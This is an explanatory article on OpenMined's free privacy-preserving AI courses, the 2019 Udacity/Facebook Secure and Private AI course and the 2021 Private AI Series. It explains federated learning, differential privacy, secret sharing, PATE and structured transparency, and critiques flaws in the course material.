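# OpenMined's courses in privacy-preserving AI: Udacity's Secure and Private AI and the Private AI Series

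## Why OpenMined began teaching privacy technology

OpenMined is a non-profit organisation and open-source community that builds free software for analysing data without seeing it. Its tools are privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people use data while limiting what anyone learns about the individuals or organisations in it. OpenMined also helped to make two free teaching programmes, with Facebook as a partner in both. Secure and Private AI appeared in 2019 on Udacity, a commercial platform for online courses, and the Private AI Series began in 2021 on OpenMined's own site.

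### Origins and aim

Andrew Trask, the founder of OpenMined, was a PhD student at Oxford when he appeared on the TWIML podcast episode *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Data Science with Andrew Trask* (2019). In *Privacy Preserving AI*, a lecture at MIT from about January 2020, he recalled an earlier job at Digital Reasoning, a company that installed AI systems inside its clients' own networks. Some clients held classified information, and others were investment banks trying to prevent insider trading. The problem he met there was that the engineers in Nashville could not look at the data their systems ran on.

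OpenMined began in 2017 as a plan for a marketplace. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenMined*, large groups of people would train AI models together without revealing their data, and they would keep ownership of the models and a share of the income. A blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls, would handle the payments. By 2019, OpenMined described itself without mentioning the marketplace. Its stated purpose, quoted in TWIML's *Secure and Private Deep Learning with Pysyft*, was to make the world more privacy-preserving by "lowering the barrier-to-entry" to private AI.

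From the start, OpenMined wanted people to be able to train models on encrypted data without being experts in either encryption or deep learning, a goal stated in an early description of its software, *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*. Trask told his MIT audience that he wanted access to a private medical dataset to be as easy as installing a software package, which programmers do with one typed command.

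OpenMined usually gave the size of its community as the number of people on its Slack chat channels. In early 2019, the release page for its software, PySyft's *A Library for Private, Secure Deep Learning*, listed more than 2,500. PySyft's page for a later release listed 3,700, and OpenMined's page for another release later that year listed 5,000. Trask said "a little over 6,000" at MIT. The sign-up page for OpenMined's *The Private AI Series* gave a figure of over 10,000 around the end of 2020, and the entry in Google Summer of Code's *Lowering the barrier of entry to privacy preserving technology* (2021) gave over 11,000. Joining a chat channel takes little effort, though, and far fewer people wrote code. Ryffel, Trask and colleagues (2018) thanked 117 contributors in *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning*.

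### Four techniques and a group of hospitals

Suppose several hospitals want a shared model that detects dementia from brain scans. Trask knew of a similar real case, in which an Oxford psychology professor wanted to study dementia but each hospital had only about five cases. The simple solution is to copy every scan to one place, but regulation and self-interest make that difficult. Trask told IBTimes UK that no hospital network wants to give its most precious asset to another.

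Removing the patients' names first does not solve the problem. Trask's example was Netflix, which once published its users' ratings with numbers in place of names. Researchers still identified people by matching their rating patterns with public ratings on IMDb. A medical record that includes a birth date and a postcode could be matched in the same way.

Federated learning trains a model on records without moving them from where they are stored. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the current model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the model, called model updates. The server combines the updates into a better model and sends that out for another round.

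But the updates are computed from the scans and can retain information about them. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out that a curious server may be able to extract information about local data from what it receives, even if it follows every rule. The finished model is also a risk because it may have memorised individual records. The model's owner may also not want to send copies to a thousand hospitals if, as in Trask's example, the model cost $10 million to develop.

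Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of an analysis, and the usual way to meet it is to add random noise. Trask explained the idea with a survey on a subject people lie about. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. If the true share of "yes" is 60%, about 55% of the answers will be "yes". The researcher can estimate the true share from the survey results, but no single "yes" proves anything about the person who gave it.

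Each hospital can add the noise to its updates before sending them. A number called epsilon measures the privacy loss, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Losses add up, so three queries with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 0.3. If a patient's scan is held by two hospitals that each use an epsilon of 1, the patient's total privacy loss is 2.

Differential privacy deliberately leaves general findings open to discovery. A study can still establish that smoking causes cancer while revealing little about whether a particular patient smokes. Differential privacy does not hide the raw records from whoever adds the noise, and the noise reduces accuracy. Ryffel and colleagues trained a model to detect diabetes on a dataset of 768 records. It was right 70.3% of the time without differential privacy, 66.1% with an epsilon of 2 and 60.6% with an epsilon of 0.5. Roughly 65%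 of the people in that dataset do not have diabetes, so a rule that always answered "no" would probably have beaten the most private version. Noise does the most harm when there are few records, as in the dementia researcher's case.

Secret sharing hides a number during a calculation by splitting it into random-looking pieces. The holders of the pieces can compute on the number together, but none can read it alone. Trask's toy version splits five into two and three and gives one piece to each of two friends. To double the hidden number, each friend doubles their own piece, giving four and six, which add up to ten. Real systems use very large random numbers so that a single piece reveals nothing about the hidden number. The hospitals could split their updates this way and reveal only the total.

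The protection fails if all the holders combine their pieces, because together they can read everything. A holder who departs from the agreed calculation can also spoil the result, unless the system checks for this. Computing on the pieces takes a lot of network traffic, and Trask put the slowdown at about thirteen times in the best deep-learning systems of the day. The total, once revealed, can leak as much as it would have without secret sharing.

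Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted. Each hospital would encrypt its update, the server would add up the encrypted numbers without reading them, and only someone with the key could decrypt the total. Phong and colleagues built such a system to stop the leak they had described, and reported that it leaked no information to the server and did not reduce the model's accuracy.

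The key is the weak point here, since anyone who has it can read any encrypted update they receive. The decrypted model can also reveal what it has memorised. The other difficulty was the amount of computation required. Trask told IBTimes UK in 2017 that homomorphic encryption suited small models, and that for big ones he preferred secure multi-party computation, which includes secret sharing. *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data* (Nandakumar, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) still described earlier work with the most general form of homomorphic encryption as work on getting predictions from a model, which takes less computation than training one.

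The hospitals would therefore need to combine several methods. OpenMined's *Towards privacy with RStudio* describes a similar combination, with federated learning to train the model where the data is stored, encryption to protect the updates in transit, and differential privacy to protect against leaks from the training data. These methods came from separate research fields, and in 2019 few people had used them together.

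### PySyft in 2019

With PySyft, OpenMined tried to make the techniques available through one set of familiar commands. PySyft is a library for the programming language Python, and in 2019 it worked mainly as an extension of PyTorch, Facebook's software for building deep-learning models.

Its basic idea was the "worker", any place where a calculation can happen, such as a hospital's data centre. A data scientist could send a list of numbers to a worker and get back a pointer, a kind of label for data held elsewhere. Ordinary PyTorch commands on the pointer ran on the worker but looked local to the data scientist. A "get" command fetched the result, and a "share" command split numbers into secret pieces distributed among several workers.

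Workers could also be virtual, meaning they were simulated on one computer. This made PySyft useful for teaching, because a student could use a laptop to practice training a model across several simulated hospitals. Chandorikar's tutorial *Introduction to Federated Learning and Privacy Preservation using PySyft and PyTorch*, written for a version of PySyft that OpenMined later retired, includes a similar exercise. Two imaginary data holders, Jake and John, together train a model to read handwritten digits from a standard public dataset, which has no private data to protect. The model classifies 93% of the test images correctly.

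OpenMined's software was not ready for real patient records. On its 2019 release pages, OpenMined warned that the software was very insecure and said "Do NOT use this code to protect data". In late 2018, Ryffel and colleagues had found that it ran 46 times slower than plain PyTorch and had no mechanism to ensure that every party behaved honestly. *A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification* (2020) explains that its secret sharing also relied on a trusted outside party to supply random numbers. Hospitals that did not trust one another would therefore have had to agree on an outside organisation that they all trusted.

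Accounts conflict on whether PySyft supported differential privacy. Ryffel and colleagues reported a working implementation in 2018, OpenMined listed the technique among PySyft's features in 2019, and Trask showed code at MIT in which a request for a raw private value failed unless the user set an epsilon. But *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, a review of the tools available in May 2020, found no differential privacy mechanism in PySyft. The features may have existed as experiments and designs but not yet reached the library that an outsider would download.

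The same review classed PySyft as a low-level tool for advanced users, who needed considerable knowledge to assemble a federated model correctly, though it credited OpenMined for its many practice notebooks. PySyft was meant to spare people the need for such expertise. The difficulty of using it helps explain why OpenMined turned to courses, since people would need training until the tools became easier to use.

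### Trask's argument

In Udacity's announcement of the first course, Trask said the most urgent barrier to a privacy-preserving world was "the lack of talented data scientists" who could use the tools (Udacity, 2019). Without them, he said, private data is either left unused, which makes models less accurate (a critical loss in healthcare), or put at risk by methods that lack proper protection. In the hospitals' case, either nobody builds the dementia model, or a well-meaning analyst removes the names from the scans and copies all the scans to one server.

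There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. The first is that the skills were scarce, and the second is that this scarcity was the main obstacle to hospitals and companies using PETs.

The skills were probably scarce. When Trask asked his MIT audience who had come across secure multi-party computation, some hands went up, and he remarked that most machine-learning people had not yet heard of it. Microsoft Research's *Private AI Bootcamp*, an account of a training event in December 2019, likewise reports a shortage of training programmes and a high demand for people with the knowledge. Microsoft had in mind PhD students who would advance methods such as homomorphic encryption, while Trask was thinking of working data scientists who would apply them. Both were also offering training at the time.

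The claim that a lack of skills is the main obstacle is much stronger, because the skills could be very scarce and a hospital's main difficulty could still be something else. If one of the hospitals hired a data scientist fluent in all four techniques, its lawyers might still refuse permission, its managers might still see the scans as an asset to guard, and PySyft would still come with a warning against using it on private data.

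Trask did not always put skills first. In 2017 he told IBTimes UK that the biggest hurdle was convincing consumers to gather their data and train models with it. In a lecture at MIT about eight months after the Udacity announcement, he said that so much data sat untapped in companies and governments because of legal risk and the worry that sharing a dataset lowers its price. He said in the same lecture that the remaining work was adoption, maturing the technology and good engineering. These statements are partly compatible with putting skills first, since the consumers belonged to the abandoned marketplace and trained people do help with engineering. Still, "most urgent" seems to be wording for a course launch more than a settled ranking.

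OpenMined's reasoning had shifted a little by the second programme. In *Announcing the Private AI Series*, OpenMined wrote that institutions worldwide needed to start using privacy technology, and that education was the most effective way to spread new skills and ways of thinking. The first course was therefore non-technical and meant for business leaders as well as software developers. This suits cases like the hospitals' project, where the person holding it up may be a manager.

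### Timeline of the two programmes

- **May 2019:** Udacity and Facebook announced Secure and Private AI on 1 May, together with scholarships for a supported version, and set 30 May for its opening to everyone.
- **November 2020:** Facebook AI (2020) announced the Private AI Series on 12 November, as a set of four courses.
- **January 2021:** OpenMined scheduled the first class of the series for 2 January.
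- **March 2021:** The second and more technical course, Foundations of Private Computation, followed at about this time.

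## The 2019 Udacity course and the Facebook scholarships

### What Facebook paid for

Facebook announced the scholarships on 1 May 2019 at F8, its annual conference for developers. Under terms Udacity published the same day, Facebook would pay for 5,000 places on a supported version of Secure and Private AI. After that first phase, 300 students would win a full scholarship for a Nanodegree, one of Udacity's longer paid programmes. Anyone else could take the course free from 30 May, but the scholarship students also got a supported online community, feedback on their work and live seminars.

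*Secure and Private AI Scholarship* (2019), the scholarship notice, required applicants to be at least 18. They would study for three months, and Udacity intended the course for people with some experience of Python and deep learning. The best students could then choose a Nanodegree in either deep learning or computer vision. Neither was a privacy programme, which made the prize an odd choice if privacy specialists were scarce, though it was probably welcome to someone starting a career.

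Neither Udacity nor Facebook appears to have published how many people applied, took up a place or finished. The 5,000 and the 300 were plans announced before anyone had enrolled. Udacity's announcement also mentions 18,000 applications, 10,000 first-phase students and winners from 149 countries, but those figures are for an earlier Facebook scholarship for learning PyTorch, as Udacity repeated in a post a week later.

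### From a simple count to random noise

Trask taught the course, which had three parts. Class Central's *Secure and Private AI* lists them as differential privacy, federated learning and encrypted computation. Students worked in notebooks, documents that mix explanation with code they can run and change. They had to install PyTorch and PySyft first, according to the instructions in Udacity's *private-ai*, the collection of course notebooks.

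In Udacity's differential privacy notebook, students first create a database of 5,000 imaginary people, each with a 1 or a 0, which could stand for having or not having a disease. They then make 5,000 "parallel databases", each missing a different person, and check how much removing that person changes the answer to a question. The largest change is the question's "sensitivity". A count of the 1s has a sensitivity of 1, because one person can add at most 1 to the total.

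Counts over thousands of people can still reveal one person's data. In one exercise, students find the value in row 10 of a database by counting the 1s in the whole database, counting them again without row 10, and subtracting. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the standard textbook, describes the same attack on a medical database. Someone asks how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and learns from the difference whether Mr X has it.

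The notebook introduces randomness as the defence, using the coin-flip survey that Trask also used at MIT. Because half the answers are random, the share of "yes" answers is halfway between the true share and 50%. The researcher estimates the true share by doubling the observed share and subtracting 50 points. If 60% say "yes", the true share is about 70%.

Doubling the share also doubles any sampling error. With 100 people, the estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a survey in which everyone told the truth. With 10,000 people, the error falls to about 1 point. The notebook doesn't give these figures, but it includes a warning that the method is inaccurate for small groups, and students can change the number of people to see this. In a harder exercise, they bias the coin and work out the new correction.

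In the survey, each person adds noise to their own answer before anyone sees it. The alternative is to collect the true answers and add noise once, to the total. This needs much less noise, but people have to trust whoever does the collecting. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, worked out how to set the amount in 2006, and Udacity's students learn their rule as a short formula:

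scale of the noise = sensitivity ÷ epsilon

The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the average size of the noise, ignoring its sign. For a count, which has a sensitivity of 1, an epsilon of 0.5 requires a scale of 2, so a true count of 2,500 would typically be off by a couple of people. An epsilon of 0.1 requires a scale of 10. Errors of either size are trivial in a count of 2,500 but serious in a count of 12.

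### Where the notebook departs from the definition

The formula is correct, but the explanation around it has three weak points. They are easiest to see against the formal definition, which the notebook reproduces from Dwork and Roth's textbook. A randomised procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for every two databases x and y that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results,

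Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) is in S] + δ

Here Pr means probability, ε is epsilon, e is the constant 2.718, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often zero.

Students measure sensitivity only on the database they have just created. Lecture notes from Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy* define it as the maximum change in a query's result over all pairs of databases that differ in one person. If nobody in a student's database has the disease, removing any person leaves the count at 0, so the notebook's code reports a sensitivity of 0. The formula then gives a noise scale of 0, and the student publishes the exact count.

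The same mistake is subtler with the mean. In a random database of 5,000 people, about half of them with a 1, removing one person moves the mean by about 0.0001. In a database with a single 1, removing that person moves it by 0.0002. A student who relied on the first measurement would add half the noise that the guarantee requires. The notebook's text gives the right rule of thumb for the mean, 1 divided by the number of people, and states that the sensitivity of a count is always 1. Students who followed the text instead of their own measurements would avoid the mistake.

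According to the notebook, an epsilon of 1 means that the "maximum distance" between the two sets of random results is 1. In the definition, epsilon limits the ratio between a result's probability with a person's record and its probability without it. When epsilon is 1 and delta is zero, that ratio can be at most about 2.72, so a result with a 10% chance without Jane's record can have at most about a 27% chance with it. When epsilon is 0.1, the chance with her record can be at most about 11%.

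In the coin-flip survey, someone whose true answer is "yes" will say "yes" 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is "no" will say "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so the survey fits this definition with an epsilon of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The notebook's wording is defensible if "distance" means the natural logarithm of the ratio, but a beginner is unlikely to read it that way. If "distance" meant the plain difference between probabilities, a limit of 1 would have no effect, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

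The notebook explains delta with a query that returns whether a count passes a threshold. On most random databases, removing one person does not change the answer, but on a few it does. The notebook treats this as an epsilon of zero with a small delta. But in Dwork and Roth's account, the probabilities come from the privacy mechanism's random choices, and the threshold query makes none. If a count is just above the threshold, removing one of the people counted is certain to change the answer, and the safety of most other databases does not protect that person.

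The sensitivity problem matters most in practice because it can lead someone to add too little noise. Someone with a vague idea of epsilon will still get the right protection if they put the right sensitivity into the formula. Udacity also sensibly advised students taking this introduction to use public software frameworks for real deployments and not to rush ahead.

### Ten hospitals vote on a label

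The differential privacy part ends with a project on PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. After a worked example about hospitals, students apply PATE to MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits.

In the example, the student's own hospital has 10,000 medical images that nobody has labelled. Ten partner hospitals have labelled images but do not want to expose their patients. The method has four steps:

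1. Each partner hospital trains a model, called a teacher, on its own images.
2. The student's hospital runs all ten teachers on each of its images, which gives ten votes per image.
3. For each image, a program counts the votes for each of ten possible labels, adds Laplace noise to every count, and keeps the label with the highest noisy count.
4. The student's hospital trains a new model on its images and these labels.

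Each patient's record belongs to only one partner hospital, so it can change only one vote. Papernot and Goodfellow explain in *Privacy and machine learning* that this protects patients' privacy. If teachers trained on separate patients all agree that an image shows cancer, they would have agreed without any one patient's record. If they are evenly split, one patient's record could tip the result, but the noise hides whether it did.

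The notebook sets epsilon to 0.1, which gives the noise a scale of 10. In its example, one image gets six of its ten votes for label 9 and one each for labels 2, 3, 6 and 8. Label 9 wins easily without noise, but it wins only about 17% of the time after noise averaging 10 votes in size is added to every count. Picking a label at random would be right 10% of the time, so a model trained on such labels would learn very little.

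The table compares this with two alternatives with the same vote shares. The first row is a direct calculation, and the other two use a formula from Papernot and colleagues for the largest possible chance that noise changes the winner.

| Teachers | Scale of noise | Lead over the nearest rival | Chance that label 9 wins | Epsilon per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 votes | about 17% | 0.2 |
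| 10 | 1 | 5 votes | at least 92% | 2 |
| 250 | 10 | 125 votes | over 99.99% | 0.2 |

With ten teachers, the hospital has to choose between useless labels and weak privacy. With more teachers, it can avoid that choice, because the leading label's margin grows while the noise stays the same. Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers. *Private kNN* (2020), a later paper on a rival method, calls the number of teachers the most critical choice in PATE and also gives 250 as a common figure.

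Ten hospitals could in principle train 250 teachers if each divided its patients into 25 groups and trained a model on each group, because the guarantee protects individual records and not whole hospitals. But each model would have less data to learn from. In Papernot and colleagues' test on MNIST, the average teacher was right only 84% of the time, although all 250 voting together, with noise, were right 93% of the time. Hospitals with five dementia cases each, as in Trask's example, would have too few cases to divide among 25 models.

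The notebook also understates the privacy loss. Its formula gives an epsilon of 0.1 per label for noise with a scale of 10, but Papernot and colleagues prove a value of 0.2. The factor of two arises because when one record changes a teacher's vote, one label loses a vote and another gains one, so two counts change. Papernot and Goodfellow use the same factor when they explain how to calculate epsilon. The original paper is inconsistent about it. The section on experiments gives an epsilon of 0.05 for noise with a scale of 20, while the paper's theorem gives 0.1.

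The number of labels matters far more than the factor of two. Labelling all 10,000 images at an epsilon of 0.2 each gives a total of 2,000 by simple addition. A tighter formula in the paper, which allows a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, lowers the total to about 500. That limits the ratio of probabilities to 2.718 to the power of 500, a number with more than 200 digits, so the guarantee has no practical meaning.

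Papernot and colleagues avoided this by asking for very few labels. For MNIST, their teachers labelled just 100 images, and the new model learned the rest from unlabelled ones. It reached 98.0% accuracy at a total epsilon of 2.04, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy protection. The total was also low because they used a more careful calculation, which adds less to epsilon for a label when the teachers strongly agree. Udacity's students tried this in a later exercise with 100 teachers, where they made all the teachers agree on some images and compared epsilon with and without the adjustment for agreement.

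A refinement of PATE labels an image only when the teachers mostly agree. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this filters out the questions that would use up the most privacy. The refinement already existed when the course opened, but the worked example uses only the original version, which is easier to code in a few lines.

### Splitting numbers between hospitals

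In the hospital example, the student's hospital adds the noise after it has received all ten votes, so it sees exactly how each partner's model voted. More noise would not change this, so the partners have to trust the student's hospital. The federated learning part of the course relies on similar trust. According to Class Central's syllabus, students combine model updates through a "trusted aggregator", a party that everyone allows to see the individual updates.

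In the third part, students learn to replace that party with secret sharing. OpenMined's *What is Secure Multi-Party Computation?* shows the basic method in a few lines of code. The program picks random numbers for all the pieces but one, then chooses the last so that the pieces add up to the secret number. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, as a clock does at twelve. OpenMined uses a very large limit, but 1,000 is enough to show the idea.

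Suppose one hospital wants to contribute the number 11 and another 122, the numbers in an OpenMined tutorial. Three people, A, B and C, will hold the pieces.

| | A | B | C | Total | After wrapping at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's number | 400 | 250 | 361 | 1,011 | 11 |
| Second hospital's number | 700 | 90 | 332 | 1,122 | 122 |
| Each holder's sum | 100 | 340 | 693 | 1,133 | 133 |

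Each holder adds their two pieces. A gets 1,100, which wraps round to 100. When the three holders combine their sums, they get 133, the correct total, and none of them has seen 11 or 122. Because of the wrapping, A's 400 is equally consistent with any secret number from 0 to 999. Even A and B together learn nothing about the first hospital's number, since C's piece could be anything.

A model update is a long list of numbers, so hospitals can add their updates in the same way. This combination of secret sharing and federated learning is the course's last topic. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder than adding them, and PySyft relied on an outside supplier of random numbers to do it.

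### Facebook's motives

Facebook paid for this training when few people trusted it with their data. About a week earlier, it had told investors to expect a fine of up to $5 billion over Cambridge Analytica, a political firm that had harvested information from up to 87 million users. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said in his F8 keynote, "I know we don't have the strongest reputation on privacy right now" (Abril, 2019, *5 Takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's F8 Keynote*). He also told developers that he believed the future was private (WIRED, *At F8, Zuckerberg Explains Facebook's Shift Toward Privacy*).

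Many observers doubted Facebook's sincerity. The day after the scholarships were announced, the Columbia Journalism Review published *Facebook pivots to privacy, but is it sincere?* (2019). Etherington (2019) wrote in *Udacity Lauches Secure and Private AI Scholarship* that funding the scholarships was "if nothing else, a good publicity move" for Facebook. She also thought Udacity stood to benefit, since it had just announced its second round of staff cuts in a year.

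OpenMined later emphasised Zuckerberg's remark in an article that presents the course as a proactive step by a company that acknowledged its troubled history. The article begins with "Today" but then describes the partnership in the past tense, so at least part of it seems to have been written afterwards. Zuckerberg made the remark on 30 April, the day before the announcement, and in Abril's report he was talking about Facebook's products. Although the remark is good evidence that Facebook knew it had a reputation to repair, it is weak evidence about why the company funded this course.

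Facebook had a commercial interest too, because the exercises gave students practice with PyTorch, Facebook's own software. Udacity openly described Facebook as investing in developers who would build AI with "tools like PyTorch". When Facebook AI announced the second programme in 2020, it listed two goals, education and promoting key technologies. This makes it likely that Facebook also wanted to promote its technologies in 2019.

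But the public also got something useful. Anyone could take the course for free, and PyTorch and PySyft were both free and open-source, so learners could use them at a hospital or a rival company without owing Facebook anything. The main project used a method developed largely at Google, and the reading list pointed students to Dwork and Roth's textbook, so the lessons were not an advertisement for Facebook's research. Facebook's *A Sneak Peek of Udacity's New Machine Learning Course* (2019) describes the company's purpose as building and advancing AI tools "for the community", which is compatible with wanting that community to use PyTorch.

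Both accounts of Facebook's motives are probably true. The publicity would be more objectionable if the course had been a substitute for changes at Facebook, because nothing in the syllabus limited what data the company collected or whom it allowed to harvest that data. A data scientist who had mastered the material could have used it to protect a hospital's patients, but not to stop another Cambridge Analytica.

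## The Private AI Series and its guest lecturers

### Four courses and a reported $600,000

In November 2020, OpenMined planned four free courses: Privacy and Society, a non-technical introduction; Foundations of Private Computation; Federated Learning Across Enterprises; and Federated Learning on Mobile. Each course would build up to a practical project, and mentors would answer questions and comment on students' work free of charge.

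The series' partners were PyTorch, Facebook AI, Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and the United Nations Global Working Group on Big Data. PyTorch was Facebook's software, so two of the four partners were in effect Facebook. The Oxford centre's influence is clearest in the series' ideas, because three of its researchers, including Trask, helped write the paper behind the introductory course.

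Analytics Drift, a trade publication, reported that PyTorch gave OpenMined $600,000 to create and deliver the courses, which would contain more than 146 hours of teaching. Neither OpenMined nor Facebook AI mentioned a sum when they announced the series, so the $600,000 figure lacks first-hand confirmation. It is plausible given OpenMined's other funding. OpenMined reported a separate $250,000 from PyTorch for fellowships, and the Sloan Foundation (2021) lists a $648,000 grant for OpenMined's software.

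### Three problems with sharing data

OpenMined had renamed the introductory course Our Privacy Opportunity by its release in early 2021. According to Sahoo's *OpenMined, In Collaboration With PyTorch, Introduces A Free Course*, it took a little over seven hours and required no previous knowledge. The course was meant to teach students to write the specification for a privacy product.

The course's framework comes from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). It starts with three problems that make people choose between sharing too much and sharing nothing. A driving licence illustrates all three. Suppose Maya, who is 24, wants to enter a bar that admits only people over 18. The door staff need to know only whether she is over 18, and she hands over her licence to prove it.

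The copy problem is that if the bar scans the licence, Maya has no control over the scan. A contract or privacy policy may forbid the bar from keeping or selling it, but OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* points out that such rules are hard to enforce.

The bundling problem is that the licence also shows her name, address and exact date of birth. She could cut out the date and show only that, but nobody would trust a scrap of card.

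The bars could instead hire a company to inspect licences and report only "yes" or "no". That company would hold everyone's details and could track where they drink, so somebody would have to supervise it, and somebody else would have to supervise the supervisor. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

### Proving an age in five parts

Structured transparency is a framework for allowing the intended use of information while preventing other uses. Trask and colleagues divide it into five parts, and a designer may not need all five. For example, Maya's phone could hold a digital licence and send a bar a single "yes" to confirm that she is old enough.

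Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it. Maya's phone can compare her date of birth with today's date and send the bar only the answer. If somebody else's computer had to do the calculation, homomorphic encryption or secret sharing could hide her date of birth there.

Output privacy limits what the recipient can infer from the answer. One "yes" reveals only that Maya is at least 18. But if the bar had asked every night when she was 17, it would have learned her birthday from the first "yes". Differential privacy would work poorly here, because adding random noise to the answer would sometimes result in children being admitted. Limiting how often the bar can ask would work better.

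Input verification shows that the answer rests on genuine information. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* suggests a digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check with a matching public key. The key would prove that its holder belongs to the group of people above the legal age without revealing which member they are. However, a 16-year-old could borrow Maya's phone and use her key. The photograph on a plastic licence guards against this, so some of the bundled information is useful, and a digital system needs another way to tie the key to its owner.

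Output verification shows that a result came from the right calculation. The bar needs to know that the phone compared the two dates and does not answer "yes" for everybody. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could confirm this. Trask and colleagues also had larger uses in mind, such as letting outside auditors test whether a bank's credit scoring is fair while the bank keeps its algorithm secret.

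Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement, for example by making the phone send Maya's name too. Suppose the licensing authority, a bar owners' association and a consumer group each hold a piece of the key that authorises changes. Each has a veto if all three must agree, but if two are enough, the authority and the bar owners can outvote the consumer group. OpenMined presents this kind of shared control as a solution to the recursive oversight problem, since no overseer has to hold all the information. It also cautioned that the tools were still in development.

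### Epsilon for beginners

Our Privacy Opportunity covered differential privacy with very little mathematics. In an example from OpenMined's lesson summary *Structured Transparency*, Trask uses the subtraction attack from the Udacity notebook to work out one student's age from the average age of 1,000 students.

To prevent this, each student adds a random number between -100 and 100 to their age before reporting it. The example conveys the idea well but does not meet the strict definition of differential privacy, because a report of 150 would reveal for certain that the student was 50 or over. The Laplace noise in the Udacity course has no upper or lower limit. According to the summary, the noise cancels out and leaves the same answer, but with 1,000 students the average would typically still be wrong by a year or two.

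The explanation of epsilon is better than Udacity's. Students learned to convert epsilon into a multiplier, which is the limit on the ratio of probabilities in the formal definition. If the multiplier is 2, joining a medical study can at most double the chance of any later event, such as a rise in the participant's insurance premiums.

But the suggested limits make little sense under the same conversion. OpenMined proposes an epsilon of 100 for a data owner who is "not too worried", and uses 20 per researcher in an example about medical records. An epsilon of 20 gives a multiplier of about 485 million, which guarantees almost nothing. A manager who used those numbers at a hospital could approve a system that met its formal limit and still exposed patients.

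### Foundations of Private Computation

The second course was much longer and required students to be comfortable with Python. According to OpenMined's *Releasing the Second Course in The Private AI Series*, lessons would begin on 16 March 2021 and continue at one or two a week, with a project at the end of April. Analytics Drift put the course at 60 hours, which works out at about nine hours of study a week over that period.

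Students would build the techniques from scratch. Besides the four techniques that the hospitals in Trask's example would need, the syllabus included:

- **Split neural networks:** a hospital runs the first layers of a model on its own scans and sends the intermediate numbers to whoever runs the rest.
- **Private set intersection:** two organisations find out which entries their lists share without revealing the others.
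- **Secure enclaves:** a processor keeps a sealed area in which a program can handle data that the computer's owner cannot read.
- **Public-key infrastructure and zero-knowledge proofs:** these supply the verification that Maya's age check needs.

Students practised with PySyft and two companion tools. Duet connected a data owner's computer with a data scientist's, and PyDP provided differential privacy. Some of the instructors had developed the tools. In the final project, students had to analyse data on a remote machine while protecting its owner's privacy, which is closer to a hospital's situation than an exercise run entirely on one laptop.

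The project appears to have run late. The references in OpenMined's *Yes, privacy is worth the effort. Here’s why* include a video from the eighth lesson, on homomorphic encryption, dated 6 May, after the project was due to finish.

### Who lectured

Trask was the main teacher of Our Privacy Opportunity, and OpenMined community members taught most of Foundations. Some of the guest lecturers appear in OpenMined's own course pages and videos, but for others the only sources are Sahoo's article and a list of "guest speakers" in OpenMined's entry for Google Summer of Code.

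| Guest | Known for | Evidence of a part in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh Raskar, MIT Media Lab | Inventing split neural networks | OpenMined named him as a teacher of Foundations |
| Pascal Paillier | An encryption system that allows addition on encrypted numbers | OpenMined named him, and a video in the encryption lesson is titled "Intro to HE from Pascal" |
| Aaron Roth | Co-writing the standard textbook on differential privacy | OpenMined cites his remarks in a video from Our Privacy Opportunity |
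| Cynthia Dwork, Harvard | Co-inventing differential privacy | Sahoo named her, and OpenMined listed her as a guest speaker |
| Ilya Mironov, Facebook | Rényi differential privacy, a way to keep tighter accounts of privacy loss | Sahoo named him |
| Helen Nissenbaum, Cornell Tech | Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy | OpenMined listed her as a guest speaker |
| Sameer Wagh | FALCON, a system for deep learning on secret-shared data | OpenMined listed him as a guest speaker |
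| Glen Weyl | *Radical Markets*, a book on redesigning markets | OpenMined listed him as a guest speaker |

There is good evidence that Raskar, Paillier and Roth took part. Roth covered the economics of privacy, particularly how the number of people willing to share data depends on the protection they get. Dwork very probably took part, because two sources connect her with the courses. Mironov plausibly did too, since he worked for the sponsor, but only one trade article names him. Sahoo wrote that such researchers would be "mentoring" students, which probably meant that they appeared in recorded lectures.

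It is less certain that Nissenbaum, Wagh and Weyl lectured in the series. OpenMined's list comes straight after a sentence about the courses, but it may also include speakers from OpenMined's 2020 conference, where Nissenbaum gave a talk on contextual integrity.

### What became of the other two courses

The course on enterprises and the course on mobile apps probably never appeared under their planned names. OpenMined kept notebooks and code for its courses in a public repository, which it last updated in March 2023. The index Ecosyste.ms lists materials there for only two courses, Foundations of Private Computation and Introduction to Remote Data Science. Our Privacy Opportunity is also missing, but it involved no programming, whereas a course on building apps would almost certainly have needed code.

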